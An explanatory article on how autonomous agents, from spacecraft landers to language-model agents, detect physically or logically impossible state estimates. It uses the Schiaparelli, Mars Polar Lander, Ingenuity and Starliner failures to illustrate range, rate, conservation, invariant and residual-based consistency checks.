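# How AI agents can detect physically or logically impossible beliefs and respond safely

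## What a state estimate is, and what a self-check can catch

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a Mars helicopter or a language model that books travel by calling software tools. No agent has direct access to the state of the world, so it works from an estimate built from sensor readings, messages and its own earlier conclusions. Engineers call this a state estimate or, more loosely, a belief, though the word does not imply consciousness. Some estimates describe things that cannot happen, such as an altitude below the ground or a walk of 7 km in ten minutes. The European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in 2016 after its computer calculated that it was below ground level. Spacecraft engineers build automatic checks for such estimates, along with procedures for tracing the cause and keeping the vehicle safe in the meantime.

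### How an agent arrives at an estimate

Dead reckoning is the simplest way to keep track of a position. A navigator takes the last known position and adds the distance covered since then in the direction of travel to estimate the present position. Håvard Grip, chief pilot of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, describes a modern version in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. An onboard motion sensor measures the helicopter's acceleration and rotation, and software adds up these measurements over time to estimate its position, speed and tilt.

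But the errors add up too. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration makes the estimated position wrong by half a metre after ten seconds and by 50 metres after a hundred. So Ingenuity also carried a camera, which photographed the ground 30 times a second. For each picture, the software read the timestamp, predicted where rocks and ripples from earlier pictures should appear at that instant, and found where they did appear. It then used the difference, called the residual, to correct the estimate.

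Kaelbling et al. (1998) give the general form of this cycle, for any agent that cannot observe its state directly. The belief state b assigns a probability to every state s the world might be in, given everything the agent has done and observed so far:

b(s) = P(s | history)

After an action a and an observation o, the agent computes a new belief b′ from the old one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

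Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after the action takes the world to s′. The sum is the dead reckoning step, and multiplying by O corrects its result using the camera. If the agent computed its old belief properly, it can use that belief in place of its whole history.

The same paper gives a small example. Four cells lie in a row, with a star in the third, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, unless a wall at either end stops it. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4, and moves east. Before it looks, the predicted probabilities are 0.067 for cell 1, 0.300 for cell 2, 0.333 for cell 3 and 0.300 for cell 4. It then sees no star, which rules out cell 3. Dividing the remaining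 probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.10 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. After a second move east, again with no star, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.74.

The number 0.667 is the denominator of the formula, which is the probability, under the old belief, of what the agent then saw. Suppose that moves never failed and the agent was certain it was in cell 1. One step east must bring it to cell 2. If it then sees the star, which can't be seen from cell 2, the denominator is zero and the formula breaks down, so the starting belief, the model of movement or the observation must be false. Many practical estimators never produce this zero because they assume bell-shaped noise, which gives even an absurd reading a tiny probability. They blend the reading into the estimate unless an engineer has added a check to prevent it.

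### Where a language-model agent keeps its beliefs

Ingenuity's software stored its altitude as a number, so a programmer could write a test for it. Language-model agents seldom store their beliefs in a form that is as easy to test. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same definition, b(s) = P(s | history), and points out that an agent's record of its task usually stays implicit in a growing text context. That context mixes old observations with newer ones and with the model's own guesses, and nothing marks which of them still hold. Even when a model writes its beliefs out, they can contradict each other. In the paper's example, a household robot's record lists a microwave as both open and closed, so the robot can't tell whether to open the door before putting a mug inside.

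Part of the belief is in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on long strings of letters generated by 40 small random processes with hidden states. The researchers knew each process, so they could calculate the correct belief state after every letter. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions, to estimate that belief state from the activations. At the best layer, the probes recovered it with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The models also used this part of the activations to make predictions. Overwriting it with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, while overwriting it with the correct belief left them about as good as before.

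This is good evidence that language models track hidden states, but weaker evidence that anyone can check those states in practice. The researchers needed the right answer to fit the probe, and nobody has a list of the hidden states of an office or a customer's account. So for most purposes, somebody has to get the agent's belief into writing before a program can test it.

### Fault, error and failure

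Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

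Ingenuity's sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, had a fault, an error and a failure. The fault was a glitch in image delivery that lost one image about 54 seconds after take-off. Every later image then arrived with the wrong timestamp, so the software predicted what the camera should see at the wrong moment, attributed the mismatch to the helicopter's motion, and kept correcting its estimates for what NASA calls "phantom errors". The error was the wrong timestamps and the estimates based on them. The failure was the external result, as the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

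It still landed safely, within about 5 metres of the intended spot. The designers had given the control system a wide margin for timing errors, and the software ignored the camera during the last part of the descent, so the swinging stopped before touchdown. Avizienis and colleagues note that many errors never affect a system's outward behaviour. A false belief is an error in this sense, and there is often some time between the belief going wrong and the system doing harm, which is when a self-check has to work.

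Sources define "error" differently. NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) defines it as the gap between the desired state and the estimated one. A helicopter that is off course, and accurately estimates that it is, has an error by that definition, although its belief is not an error as Avizienis and colleagues define the term.

Spacecraft engineers call their approach to handling faults FDIR, short for fault detection, isolation and recovery. NASA's *Fault-Detection, Fault-Isolation and Recovery (FDIR) Techniques*, a practice note from the International Space Station programme, illustrates detection with a light switch. If someone flips the switch and the room stays dark, there is a fault. Isolation means finding out whether the fault is in the switch, the bulb, the power source or the wiring. Recovery restores the function, ideally with a spare part. If there is no spare, another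 system may be able to do the job. For example, if a cooling loop on the station fails, the crew's air system can blow cool air over the electronics. If there is no alternative, the system runs at reduced capacity, as when damaged solar panels force the station to cut power to less critical equipment.

### Impossible, implausible, and wrong but coherent

Detecting that a room is dark is easy, but the difficulty of detecting a wrong belief depends on how it is wrong. Suppose a car has a 50-litre fuel tank, and the driver has a belief about how much fuel is in it.

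A belief is impossible when it violates a law of nature, a definition or another fact that is certain. For example, if the driver's notes record 60 litres of fuel in a tank that can't hold that much, an agent can reject the belief without looking at the car. Often each value is plausible alone, but the combination is impossible. A distance of 7 km is ordinary and so is a time of ten minutes, but together they give a speed of 42 km/h, which is faster than anyone can walk. The contradiction proves that at least one of the distance, the time and the word "walk" is wrong, but not which. The result also depends on the facts that the check treats as certain, such as a hiker's location. An altitude of minus 400 metres is absurd in the Alps but normal on the shore of the Dead Sea.

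If a driver believes the tank is full after a whole day on the road, the belief is implausible, but it could be true because another member of the family may have filled it up. A check for implausible beliefs therefore needs a threshold for how unlikely a belief must be before the check flags it, and it will sometimes raise a false alarm. It may also correctly flag something unusual that turns out to be harmless. NASA distinguishes an anomaly, which is unexpected, from a failure, which is unacceptable. A strange power reading that does the spacecraft no harm is only an anomaly, while a cooler that runs out of coolant on schedule is an expected failure.

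Now suppose that the gauge has stuck at the halfway mark and the 50-litre tank holds 8 litres. The driver believes it holds 25. This belief is wrong but coherent, because 25 litres is a normal amount for the tank and agrees with the only instrument on the dashboard.

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) asked 149 people to sort short phrases into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. Baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible because of physics, while baking a cake inside a sigh is nonsense because a sigh has no inside. People readily told the two categories apart, but their likelihood ratings for both were near zero and were not statistically different. A likelihood score alone therefore loses information needed to repair a belief. An altitude of "Tuesday" is a type error, which a program can reject with no knowledge of physics, but detecting an altitude below the ground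 requires a map of the terrain.

Language models appear to represent these differences internally. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that a model's activations separate such categories better than the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. Measuring how often agents act on these differences during a task requires experiments on agents.

A self-check compares a belief with a list of constraints and raises an alarm when the belief breaks one. It misses the many false beliefs that break none. An alarm is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Adding constraints catches more false beliefs but cannot catch them all, because almost any true state has a false one close to it that satisfies the same constraints.

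*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a version of this in question answering. A popular way to catch a language model's mistakes is to ask the same question many times and distrust answers that vary. The researchers separated mistakes that varied from mistakes the model repeated in all 15 extra samples, then scored detectors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On science questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, a detector that measures how much the answers vary in meaning scored 0.88 on the varying mistakes and 0.46 on the repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying mistakes, but their repeated mistakes stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

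Using a second model did help. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. For Llama 3.1 8B's repeated mistakes, combining a probe on its own activations with a probe on another model's raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87, which is still far from reliable.

The driver is in the same position, because rereading the stuck gauge gives the same answer every time. But if the odometer shows another 100 km, which should burn several litres, and the needle has not moved, the reading becomes hard to believe. Whether a false belief is coherent depends on the evidence at hand, and new evidence from a different source can make it implausible or impossible. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) makes this argument about language-model agents. When a stored belief is out of date, the information needed to correct it is in the environment,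 and the agent cannot get it by reflection.

### Why a false belief does more damage in an agent

When a system only answers questions, a wrong answer can do limited harm, because a reader may doubt it and the next question starts afresh. An agent acts on its beliefs and carries them forward. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in equations. The agent makes a plan from its belief and its goal, then chooses an action from the plan, and the action changes the world. The agent observes the result, stores it in memory and computes its next belief from the last one, so an error at any step becomes an input to every later step.

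An agent that handles refunds might wrongly believe that a customer has not received one and pay again. The money is lost, and the agent's notes show one refund instead of two. A later step that totals the day's refunds from those notes will get the wrong figure even though its arithmetic is correct. Song and Cai stress that a false belief can spread through later decisions even when every step of reasoning is logical. Checking the reasoning for mistakes will therefore not reveal the false belief.

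Lin and colleagues add that agents act on physical equipment, where errors do more harm. Their paper is a survey and argues this without measuring it, but the Ingenuity helicopter supports the claim. Its control system made 500 adjustments a second, each relying on the latest estimate. However, an agent can check its environment again, which a system that only answers questions usually cannot do. Checking takes time, though, and in Song and Cai's experiments each check used up a step that could have gone toward the task.

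Checking therefore starts with the simplest tests, which reject values and events that cannot occur. The next step is to compare independent sources, which can expose some false beliefs that are consistent on their own. Even working sensors disagree a little, so engineers have to decide how large a disagreement must be, and how long it must last, to trigger an alarm. They also have to test whether the alarm goes off when it should. After an alarm, a person or a program must work out which belief is wrong. The response comes last, although a spacecraft often enters a safe state before anyone knows the cause.

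## Writing checks for values and events that cannot occur

A reasonableness check, also called a plausibility check or sanity check, tests whether a value or event is possible given physical limits, recent history and the phase of the task. Most such checks take only a line or two of code. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the European Space Agency (ESA) inquiry report on the Schiaparelli crash, found that no software on the lander tested whether its computed altitude was plausible.

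### How Schiaparelli computed an altitude below the ground

Schiaparelli entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016. It carried one inertial measurement unit, with gyroscopes to measure how fast the module was turning and accelerometers to measure every force on it except gravity. It also had a radar to measure the distance to the ground. During the descent, the software calculated which way the module was pointing by dead reckoning from the gyroscope readings.

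The parachute opened about three minutes after entry, at roughly twice the speed of sound, and the module began to swing beneath it about 2.5 times a second. One swing was too fast for the gyroscope to measure. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) puts the sensor's limit at about 187.5 degrees per second and the length of the saturation at about one second. A saturated sensor shows only that the true value is beyond its range. The unit raised a flag to signal this, but while the flag was up, the software assumed that the module was turning steadily at the limit. The module was actually swinging back and forth, so most of its turning cancelled out. A constant 187.5 degrees per second adds up to 165 degrees in 0.88 seconds, which is about the error the board found in the computer's estimate of the orientation,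 which had the module hanging almost upside down.

The project team had believed the flag would stay set for 15 milliseconds. Over that time, the same calculation gives less than 3 degrees, and the board thought the landing would probably have succeeded in that case.

For almost a minute the wrong orientation did no harm. A timer released the front heat shield, and the radar came on at 14:46:19 and returned good ranges. But a radar on a tilted module measures a slanted distance, so the software had to convert it into an altitude:

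h = s · cos α

Here h is the altitude, s is the measured range and α is the angle between the radar's axis and the vertical. If the module hangs straight, α is zero and the altitude equals the range. The true range was about 4 km at the time, and the cosine of 165 degrees is −0.966, so the calculated altitude is about −3.9 km.

The software had one relevant check, which compared the changes in altitude and velocity from the radar with those from the inertial unit. It correctly detected that the two disagreed, and the disagreement lasted more than five seconds. But the designers had decided that the module could not land without its radar, so after five seconds the software used the radar data anyway and combined the radar's correct ranges with the wrong orientation.

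The rules that came next would have been sensible for a true altitude. The software was to release the parachute and back shell once the altitude fell below a calculated limit, and −3.9 km is below any such limit. The thrusters started two seconds after the release. To decide when to stop them, the software estimated the module's energy, which for each kilogram is

E/m = g · h + ½v²

A lander that is low and slow has little energy left, so the software cut the engines when the calculated energy dropped below a threshold. Aboudan and colleagues calculated from the radar ranges that the module was descending at about 79 m/s, which makes the speed term about 3,100 joules per kilogram. With Martian gravity of about 3.7 m/s², the height term should have been about +14,800, but an altitude of −3.9 km made it −14,300 and the total −11,200 instead of +17,900. The total met the cut-off rule immediately,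 and the engines stopped after three seconds, as soon as the thruster logic allowed, with the module about 3.7 km above the ground. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) gives the planned burn as 30 seconds. The module fell for 34 seconds and hit the surface at about 540 km/h.

### The five checks the board recommended

The board's Recommendation 05 lists five checks, each in a single phrase. A programmer has to supply many other details, such as what to measure from and which limit to use.

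The first entry is "Check on attitude", meaning orientation. Elsewhere, Tolker-Nielsen explains that Schiaparelli's estimated attitude was clearly impossible because the radar was receiving echoes from the surface of Mars, which it could not have done while pointing at the sky. So if an echo arrives, α must be less than 90 degrees. This limit leaves plenty of room for real tilts, since the reconstruction by Aboudan and colleagues found that wind tilted the module by no more than about 28 degrees while the radar was on.

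The check that rejects negative altitudes is valid only for height above the local ground. Planetary scientists often measure altitude from a reference sphere instead. The plain where Schiaparelli came down lies 1,440 metres below the sphere used for Mars, so altitude measured from that sphere would have turned negative even during a perfect landing.

The module's downward acceleration during the final descent cannot exceed gravity, because the parachute and the engines only slow the fall. If the estimated rate of descent goes from 79 to 90 m/s within one second, the implied acceleration is 11 m/s², about three times Martian gravity, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong. This check would miss an altitude that is wrong by a constant amount.

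The next check is on the size of the change in altitude. The board uses Schiaparelli's numbers as an example, saying that altitude cannot go from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second. At 79 m/s, the module needed about 47 seconds to cover that distance.

The last check compares the measurements with the timeline engineers calculated before the flight. They expected touchdown at 14:48:05 after about 30 seconds of thrust. The engines should therefore have started around 14:47:35, but they started 44 seconds early. An early start is implausible but not impossible, because a thin atmosphere or a strong wind could shift the schedule by some seconds.

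The five checks also differ in how soon they could have raised an alarm. A test of the orientation could have run as soon as the swinging died down, more than a minute before the software released the parachute. The altitude tests had to wait for the radar, which left at most half a minute before the release. Under a design rule in NASA's draft handbook, detection, diagnosis and response together must take less time than the fault takes to cause irreversible damage. Schiaparelli reached that point when the software released the parachute, so a check that ran only at engine cut-off would have come too late.

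An alarm alone would not have been enough, since the module had already raised one and carried on. The board believed the module could still have landed safely with the equipment on board, but only if the designers had added fallback landing modes.

### Four kinds of check on numbers

The same reasoning works for other agents and other quantities. Most numerical checks belong to one of four types.

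A range check sets a lower and an upper limit on a value:

L ≤ x ≤ U

The limits often depend on the phase of the task. Aboudan and colleagues found a real peak of 101.5 m/s² in the accelerometer data from when Schiaparelli's parachute opened. The same reading during the engine burn would have been impossible, because nine 400-newton engines can accelerate a 280 kg lander at no more than about 13 m/s². Sensors also have limits, so if a reading is exactly at the end of the instrument's scale, the software should record it as "at least this much" and stop treating it as a measurement. On Schiaparelli, this would have caught the problem before it produced a wrong angle.

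A rate check limits how far a value can move between two readings:

|x₂ − x₁| ≤ r · (t₂ − t₁) + 2e

Here r is the fastest possible rate of change and e is the largest error expected in one reading. The 2e term matters most when readings come quickly. Schiaparelli's radar sent a range every tenth of a second, in which time the module fell about 8 metres. If each reading can be wrong by 10 metres, two valid readings can differ by 28 metres, which looks like a speed of 280 m/s. Without the 2e term, the check would constantly raise false alarms. The value of r also has to cover everything that can change the number, including the terrain. A lander's height above the ground increases suddenly when it passes over the edge of a cliff, and in 2023 the Japanese lunar lander HAKUTO-R rejected correct altitude data in this situation.

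Conservation checks work for anything that does not appear or vanish by itself, such as money, fuel or stock:

amount now = amount before + what came in − what went out

If a storeroom held 40 laptops, received 12 and handed out 5, it should now hold 47. If an agent counts 52, either the count is wrong or the records are incomplete. Often an inequality is enough, such as the rule that refunds never exceed the amount paid. But the figures must come from somewhere other than the belief being tested, so the refund check must use the payment system's ledger, not the agent's own notes.

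Conservation of energy gives another way to catch Schiaparelli's error. A module falling at a steady 79 m/s loses g · v, or about 290 joules per kilogram, every second. The jump from +17,900 to −11,200 joules per kilogram was a loss of 29,100 in a single step, which would take about 100 seconds at that speed.

The fourth type compares the belief with the agent's own commands. An agent usually knows what it has ordered and roughly what the order should have achieved, so it can predict the change and compare:

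|measured change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

Schiaparelli's engines could slow the module by at most 13 m/s each second, and gravity offset 3.7 m/s of that. Three seconds of thrust could therefore remove only about 27 m/s from its speed of 79 m/s, so the module had to be falling at 50 m/s or more when the software switched to its after-landing mode. This calculation needs no sensor readings after ignition, only the speed before the burn and the length of the burn. The check also works in reverse, because a large change that nobody commanded needs an explanation.

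### Checks on events, phases and clocks

Schiaparelli's false belief was a number, but a false belief can also be a yes-or-no value, which has no range to test. A programmer can instead write an invariant, a statement that must always hold, usually in the form "if this is true, that must also be true".

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, most probably because a false touchdown signal caused its engines to shut down 40 metres above the ground. The cause is uncertain because the lander sent no data during its descent. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, listed seven plausible causes but found compelling evidence for this one.

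Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt usually triggered a false contact signal from a sensor, which lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds in most tests. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings, and one between 10 and 20 milliseconds might, depending on when the readings fell. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and each time at least one leg gave a signal long enough to count as a touchdown.

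The software stored the result in a variable and never cleared it. About a minute later, the radar measured 40 metres and the software began to use the touchdown variable. It first tested the sensors and marked any that were signalling contact at that moment as broken. The jolt had passed by then, so the sensors read correctly and passed the test. But the variable still held "yes", so the engines would have shut down almost at once. Falling from 40 metres with an initial speed of 13 m/s, the lander would have hit the ground at 22 m/s, about nine times the planned speed.

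The check tested the sensor, but the software acted on a conclusion it had stored a minute earlier. The Mars 2001 lander project fixed the fault with one line of code that resets the variable before each new reading.

Several invariants would have exposed the false belief without anyone knowing about the jolt. One concerns the order of events:

if touchdown has occurred, the lander has already left its parachute

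The lander was still under its parachute when the legs unfolded, so a touchdown recorded at that point was impossible. Another concerns states that exclude each other:

if the lander is on the ground, it is not 40 metres above the ground

After the radar measured a height of 40 metres, the software switched it off and needed another way to judge the last stretch. It could have used elapsed time. Even in free fall, a lander that starts at 13 m/s takes 2.3 seconds to cover 40 metres, or 1.8 seconds if the radar had read 10 metres too high. Any touchdown reported less than 1.8 seconds after the radar reading is therefore false. This check would also have suited the engines, which had to stop within 50 milliseconds of a real touchdown to keep the lander from tipping over. Waiting for many more readings could have missed that deadline, but checking a clock causes no delay.

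Rules like these depend on knowing the time and the phase of the mission, and an agent can be wrong about both. Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first uncrewed test flight on 20 December 2019. The capsule set its mission clock by reading the time from its Atlas V rocket. According to NASA's summary of the independent review, a coding error made the capsule read the time before the final countdown had begun, when the rocket had not yet set the correct value. The clock was wrong by 11 hours, according to a SpaceNews report quoted in Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened During Boeing's Starliner Mission to the ISS?*.

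The rocket released the Starliner capsule short of a stable orbit, as planned, and 31 minutes after lift-off the capsule was due to fire its engines for 40 seconds to reach one. It did not fire them because its clock indicated that the burn was already over (Aviation Week, *Timer Glitch Scuttles Starliner ISS Docking*). A spacecraft normally lets its pointing drift a little before firing a thruster to correct it, but it allows much less drift during an important burn. Starliner applied the stricter limit at the wrong time and used so much fuel on small corrections that it could no longer reach the station (NASASpaceflight, 2019). Controllers tried to order the burn from the ground, but a communication problem interfered.

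A clock offers plenty to check. It must read zero at lift-off and must never run backwards. It must also agree with events whose time is known. Separation from the rocket comes after lift-off and before the burn, which gives the invariant

if the capsule has just left its rocket, the mission clock reads between 0 and 31 minutes

A clock that is 11 hours off fails this test whether it is fast or slow. A check against commands would also have worked, because a completed burn means the engines have fired for about 40 seconds since separation, and Starliner's had not.

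The flight also shows a weakness in limits that vary by phase. If the agent has the phase wrong, it applies the wrong limits, and behaviour that is badly wrong for the actual phase can pass every test. Starliner's tight control was correct for the phase its software had selected. At least one check on the phase must therefore use physical events, such as a separation or measured engine thrust, rather than the variable that stores the phase.

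### Deriving the checks from hazards

All of these invariants are easy to write after an accident. To find them beforehand, it helps to begin with the commands that nobody can take back, such as releasing a parachute or paying out money. For each one, the designer asks what the agent must believe before it gives the command, where each part of that belief comes from, and what would happen if that part were wrong. The last question is to ask what else the agent can observe that would contradict the error. For the engine cut-off of a lander like Schiaparelli, the answers might begin like this:

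| Source of the belief | What if it is wrong? | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar range | The echo comes from the discarded heat shield | The range grows while the lander descends |
| Gyroscope rate | The module turns faster than the sensor can measure | The reading sits exactly at its limit |
| Orientation | Earlier errors have added up | Echoes arrive although the radar should be pointing at the sky |
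| Mission clock | It started at the wrong moment | A known event falls outside its time window |

Schiaparelli's altitude was the product of a radar range and a cosine that depended on the module's estimated orientation, so an error in either could make the altitude wrong. Tolker-Nielsen found that the designers considered only faults in the radar and treated the estimated orientation as perfect. They therefore took a failed consistency check to mean a bad radar. Since the module needed its radar to land, the software used it anyway, without checking whether the orientation was at fault.

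The team left it out because they did not expect the gyroscope to saturate. Simulations before the flight had produced turning rates above 150 degrees per second, and the sensor's limit seemed safely higher, by about 25%. But the simulated parachute opened more gently than real ones do at such speeds. The model omitted the pulsing of the canopy's area, which the board concluded could alone explain the high rates. Even thousands of simulated landings are weak evidence of safety if they all share an error like this. When NASA engineers ran a more detailed model after the crash, a considerable number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit.

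The board recommended that engineers work through what happens if something goes wrong at each event that changes the vehicle, such as a parachute opening or a shield dropping away, including cases where some equipment is already degraded. They should also vary each important parameter up and down by a fixed percentage, measure how far the result moves, and then deliberately combine the worst values rather than rely on random sampling to find them. The board added that a lander with no spare equipment still needs this analysis. The project was short of money throughout, and the team had given up its backup electronics. Under pressure to meet the launch date, the team then also took shortcuts in fault detection.

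Some of Mars Polar Lander's engineers knew about the false signals, which a leg test had shown on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, the programmers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. The original system requirements included a rule against using the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40 metres. JPL found that this rule was lost when engineers turned the system requirements into software requirements. The rule had never mentioned false signals, so a programmer who read it could not have told what it was for. A check is more likely to survive if its written requirement names the hazard it guards against.

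Testing also missed the fault. The team simulated a sensor stuck on, which the software handled correctly, but not one that flickered. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the real touchdown code running, but a mistake in a wiring drawing had disconnected the sensors. Technicians corrected the wiring and did not repeat the test. An engineer testing the 2001 lander exposed the fault after the loss by pressing the touchdown button too early and releasing it. The engineer was surprised when the engines shut down later in the run.

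Engineers have two standard methods for this kind of search, but listing a hazard is of little use unless someone then runs the software with the bad input. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works down to everything that could cause it. A failure modes analysis starts with the parts and works up to the effects of each one breaking. The Mars Polar Lander project did a failure modes analysis before launch but no fault tree for the system as a whole. After NASA lost the lander's sister craft in September 1999, a team of more than 50 senior experts made a fault tree for the landing. It included a false touchdown signal, the probable cause of the lander's loss. The experts had no concerns about it after the contractor explained how the software worked, and their final report came out two days before the landing.

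The same report describes a safety check that could never have worked. If the lander's radio receiver failed, the software was supposed to switch to a spare after 24 hours without a command from Earth. But the timer reset to 24 hours each time the lander woke from sleep, and the lander never stayed awake that long. The software also skipped the timer until the lander had received its first command after landing, which was impossible with a broken receiver. In most cases, a later programmed sequence would have switched receivers anyway. Still, whoever writes a check should ask whether the condition that triggers it can occur.

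Checking the other phases of a mission after one error can quickly reveal another. After Starliner's clock error, Boeing and NASA looked for other coding mistakes that could do damage. They found one in the sequence that separates the crew capsule from its service module, and corrected it before the separation. The review team later asked for 61 corrective and preventive actions, and NASA decided to recheck every hazard report that relied on software for protection.

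NASA's handbook says that both standard methods leave significant gaps, and it recommends tracing how each fault spreads from one part of the system to the next. It also warns that the fault that looks worst may not be the most dangerous. For example, a small fuel leak can be more dangerous than a large one because it is harder to notice and can drain the tank before any alarm goes off.

A 165-degree error in Schiaparelli's estimated tilt turned an altitude of 4 km into −3.9 km, which a sign check would catch at once. With a 60-degree error, the cosine would have been 0.5 and the computed altitude 2 km. That is an ordinary altitude for a lander under a parachute, and the radar would still have seemed to point at the ground. The software would have released the parachute at twice the intended height, and neither the sign check nor the echo check would have detected the error. To catch an error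 like that, the software needs a second estimate of the altitude or tilt to compare with the first.

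## Comparing independent estimates of the same quantity

A second gyroscope of the same model would not have exposed a 60-degree error in Schiaparelli's estimated tilt, because it would have reached its limit during the same swing. But the software could have compared the module's computed rate of descent with the rate expected under its parachute, which engineers can calculate from the module's weight and the parachute's design without using a gyroscope. The error would have halved every computed altitude, so the computed altitude would have dropped at about 40 m/s while the module fell at 79 m/s. The Martian air would have had to be four times denser than expected to slow the module to 40 m/s.

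### Duplicate sensors and analytic redundancy

The simplest second estimate comes from a second sensor of the same type. Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes the comparison as

y₁ = y₂

where y₁ and y₂ are the two readings, leaving out noise. If they differ by more than noise can explain, at least one sensor is wrong, and a third sensor makes a majority vote possible. This takes almost no theory, but it takes a lot of hardware. It also cannot reveal that an engine has failed to obey a command, because it compares sensors only with other sensors.

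Analytic redundancy replaces the duplicate with a calculation from different measurements. Chow's example checks a speed sensor against an accelerometer:

v(k+1) = v(k) + T · a(k)

Here v(k) is the speed at step k, a(k) is the acceleration and T is the time between steps. A car moving at 20 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second should reach 21 m/s. If the speed sensor then reads 25 m/s, either it or the accelerometer is wrong. The check needs the equation as a model of how the quantities depend on each other, because a speed can't be compared directly with an acceleration.

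A model can also include the agent's commands. Chow gives the equation v(k+1) = αv(k) + T · u(k), where u is the commanded engine force divided by the vehicle's mass, and α is a number between 0 and 1 representing friction and drag. If the speed sensor works and the equation fails, either the engine or the model is at fault. Suppose the software uses 0.99 for α and the true value is 0.98. At 20 m/s, a healthy vehicle will then be 0.2 m/s slower than predicted at every step, which looks like a weak engine.

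The reliability of the check depends on which model it uses. Chow points out that an aircraft's speed and acceleration are related in two ways. First, speed affects the aerodynamic forces, and therefore the acceleration, but engineers know this relationship only from experiments and it can be rather inaccurate. Second, acceleration is by definition the rate of change of speed. A check based on the definition keeps working when the aerodynamic data are poor. Chow took this approach from a project on sensors for NASA's F-8 research aircraft, where Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978) noted that their technique could easily extend to a sensor with no duplicate. Flight tests followed, and *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) describes them as by far the most successful trial of such methods up to then.

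### How large a disagreement is too large

Two healthy estimates never agree exactly, so the software has to judge a disagreement against the errors it should expect. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, set out the standard method. It starts with the residual:

r = y − h(x)

Here y is the reading, x is the current state estimate, and h converts a state into the reading the sensor should give. For a radar on a tilted lander, x contains the altitude and the tilt, and h(x) is the altitude divided by the cosine of the tilt.

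The next step is to calculate how much the residual should vary when nothing is wrong:

W = H P Hᵀ + R

P is the covariance of the state estimate, as calculated by the estimator. It describes how uncertain each part of the estimate is and how the errors are related. R is the covariance of the sensor's noise. H is a matrix of how much each expected reading changes when each part of the state changes slightly, and Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. The product HPHᵀ converts uncertainty about the state into uncertainty about the expected reading. If the sensor's noise is independent of the errors in the state estimate, adding R gives W, the covariance of the residual.

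The test statistic combines the two:

d² = rᵀ W⁻¹ r

W⁻¹ is the inverse of W. With a single reading, the formula reduces to r²/W, the square of the number of standard deviations between the reading and its expected value.

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so does the residual. Multiplying r by W^(−1/2), the inverse square root of W, then gives m independent numbers z₁ to zₘ, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one, where m is the number of readings. The statistic is the sum of their squares:

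d² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₘ²

By definition, this sum has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, so the software can look up how often a healthy system would produce a value at least as large as the one it calculated.

Suppose a lander estimates its altitude at 1,000 metres with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and its altimeter has a standard deviation of 15 metres. The altimeter measures altitude directly, so H is 1 and

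W = 20² + 15² = 625

which is a standard deviation of 25 metres. Suppose also that the engineers have set the limit for d² at 6.63, which 99% of healthy readings satisfy. If the altimeter reads 1,040 metres, the residual is 40 and d² is 1,600/625, or 2.56. The reading passes, and about one healthy reading in nine would be at least this far off. If the altimeter reads 1,100 metres, d² is 10,000/625, or 16, and the reading fails. A healthy system would produce such a gap about once in 16,000 readings.

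With several readings, the formula can also detect implausible combinations of readings that each look ordinary alone. Suppose a lander has two altimeters, each with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and an altitude estimate with a standard deviation of 30 metres. If both altimeters read 45 metres above the estimate, d² is only 2.1, well below the 99% limit of 9.21 for two readings, because an error in the estimate would shift both residuals together. If one reads 45 metres above the estimate and the other 45 metres below, the residuals are the same size, but d² is 40.5, far over the limit.

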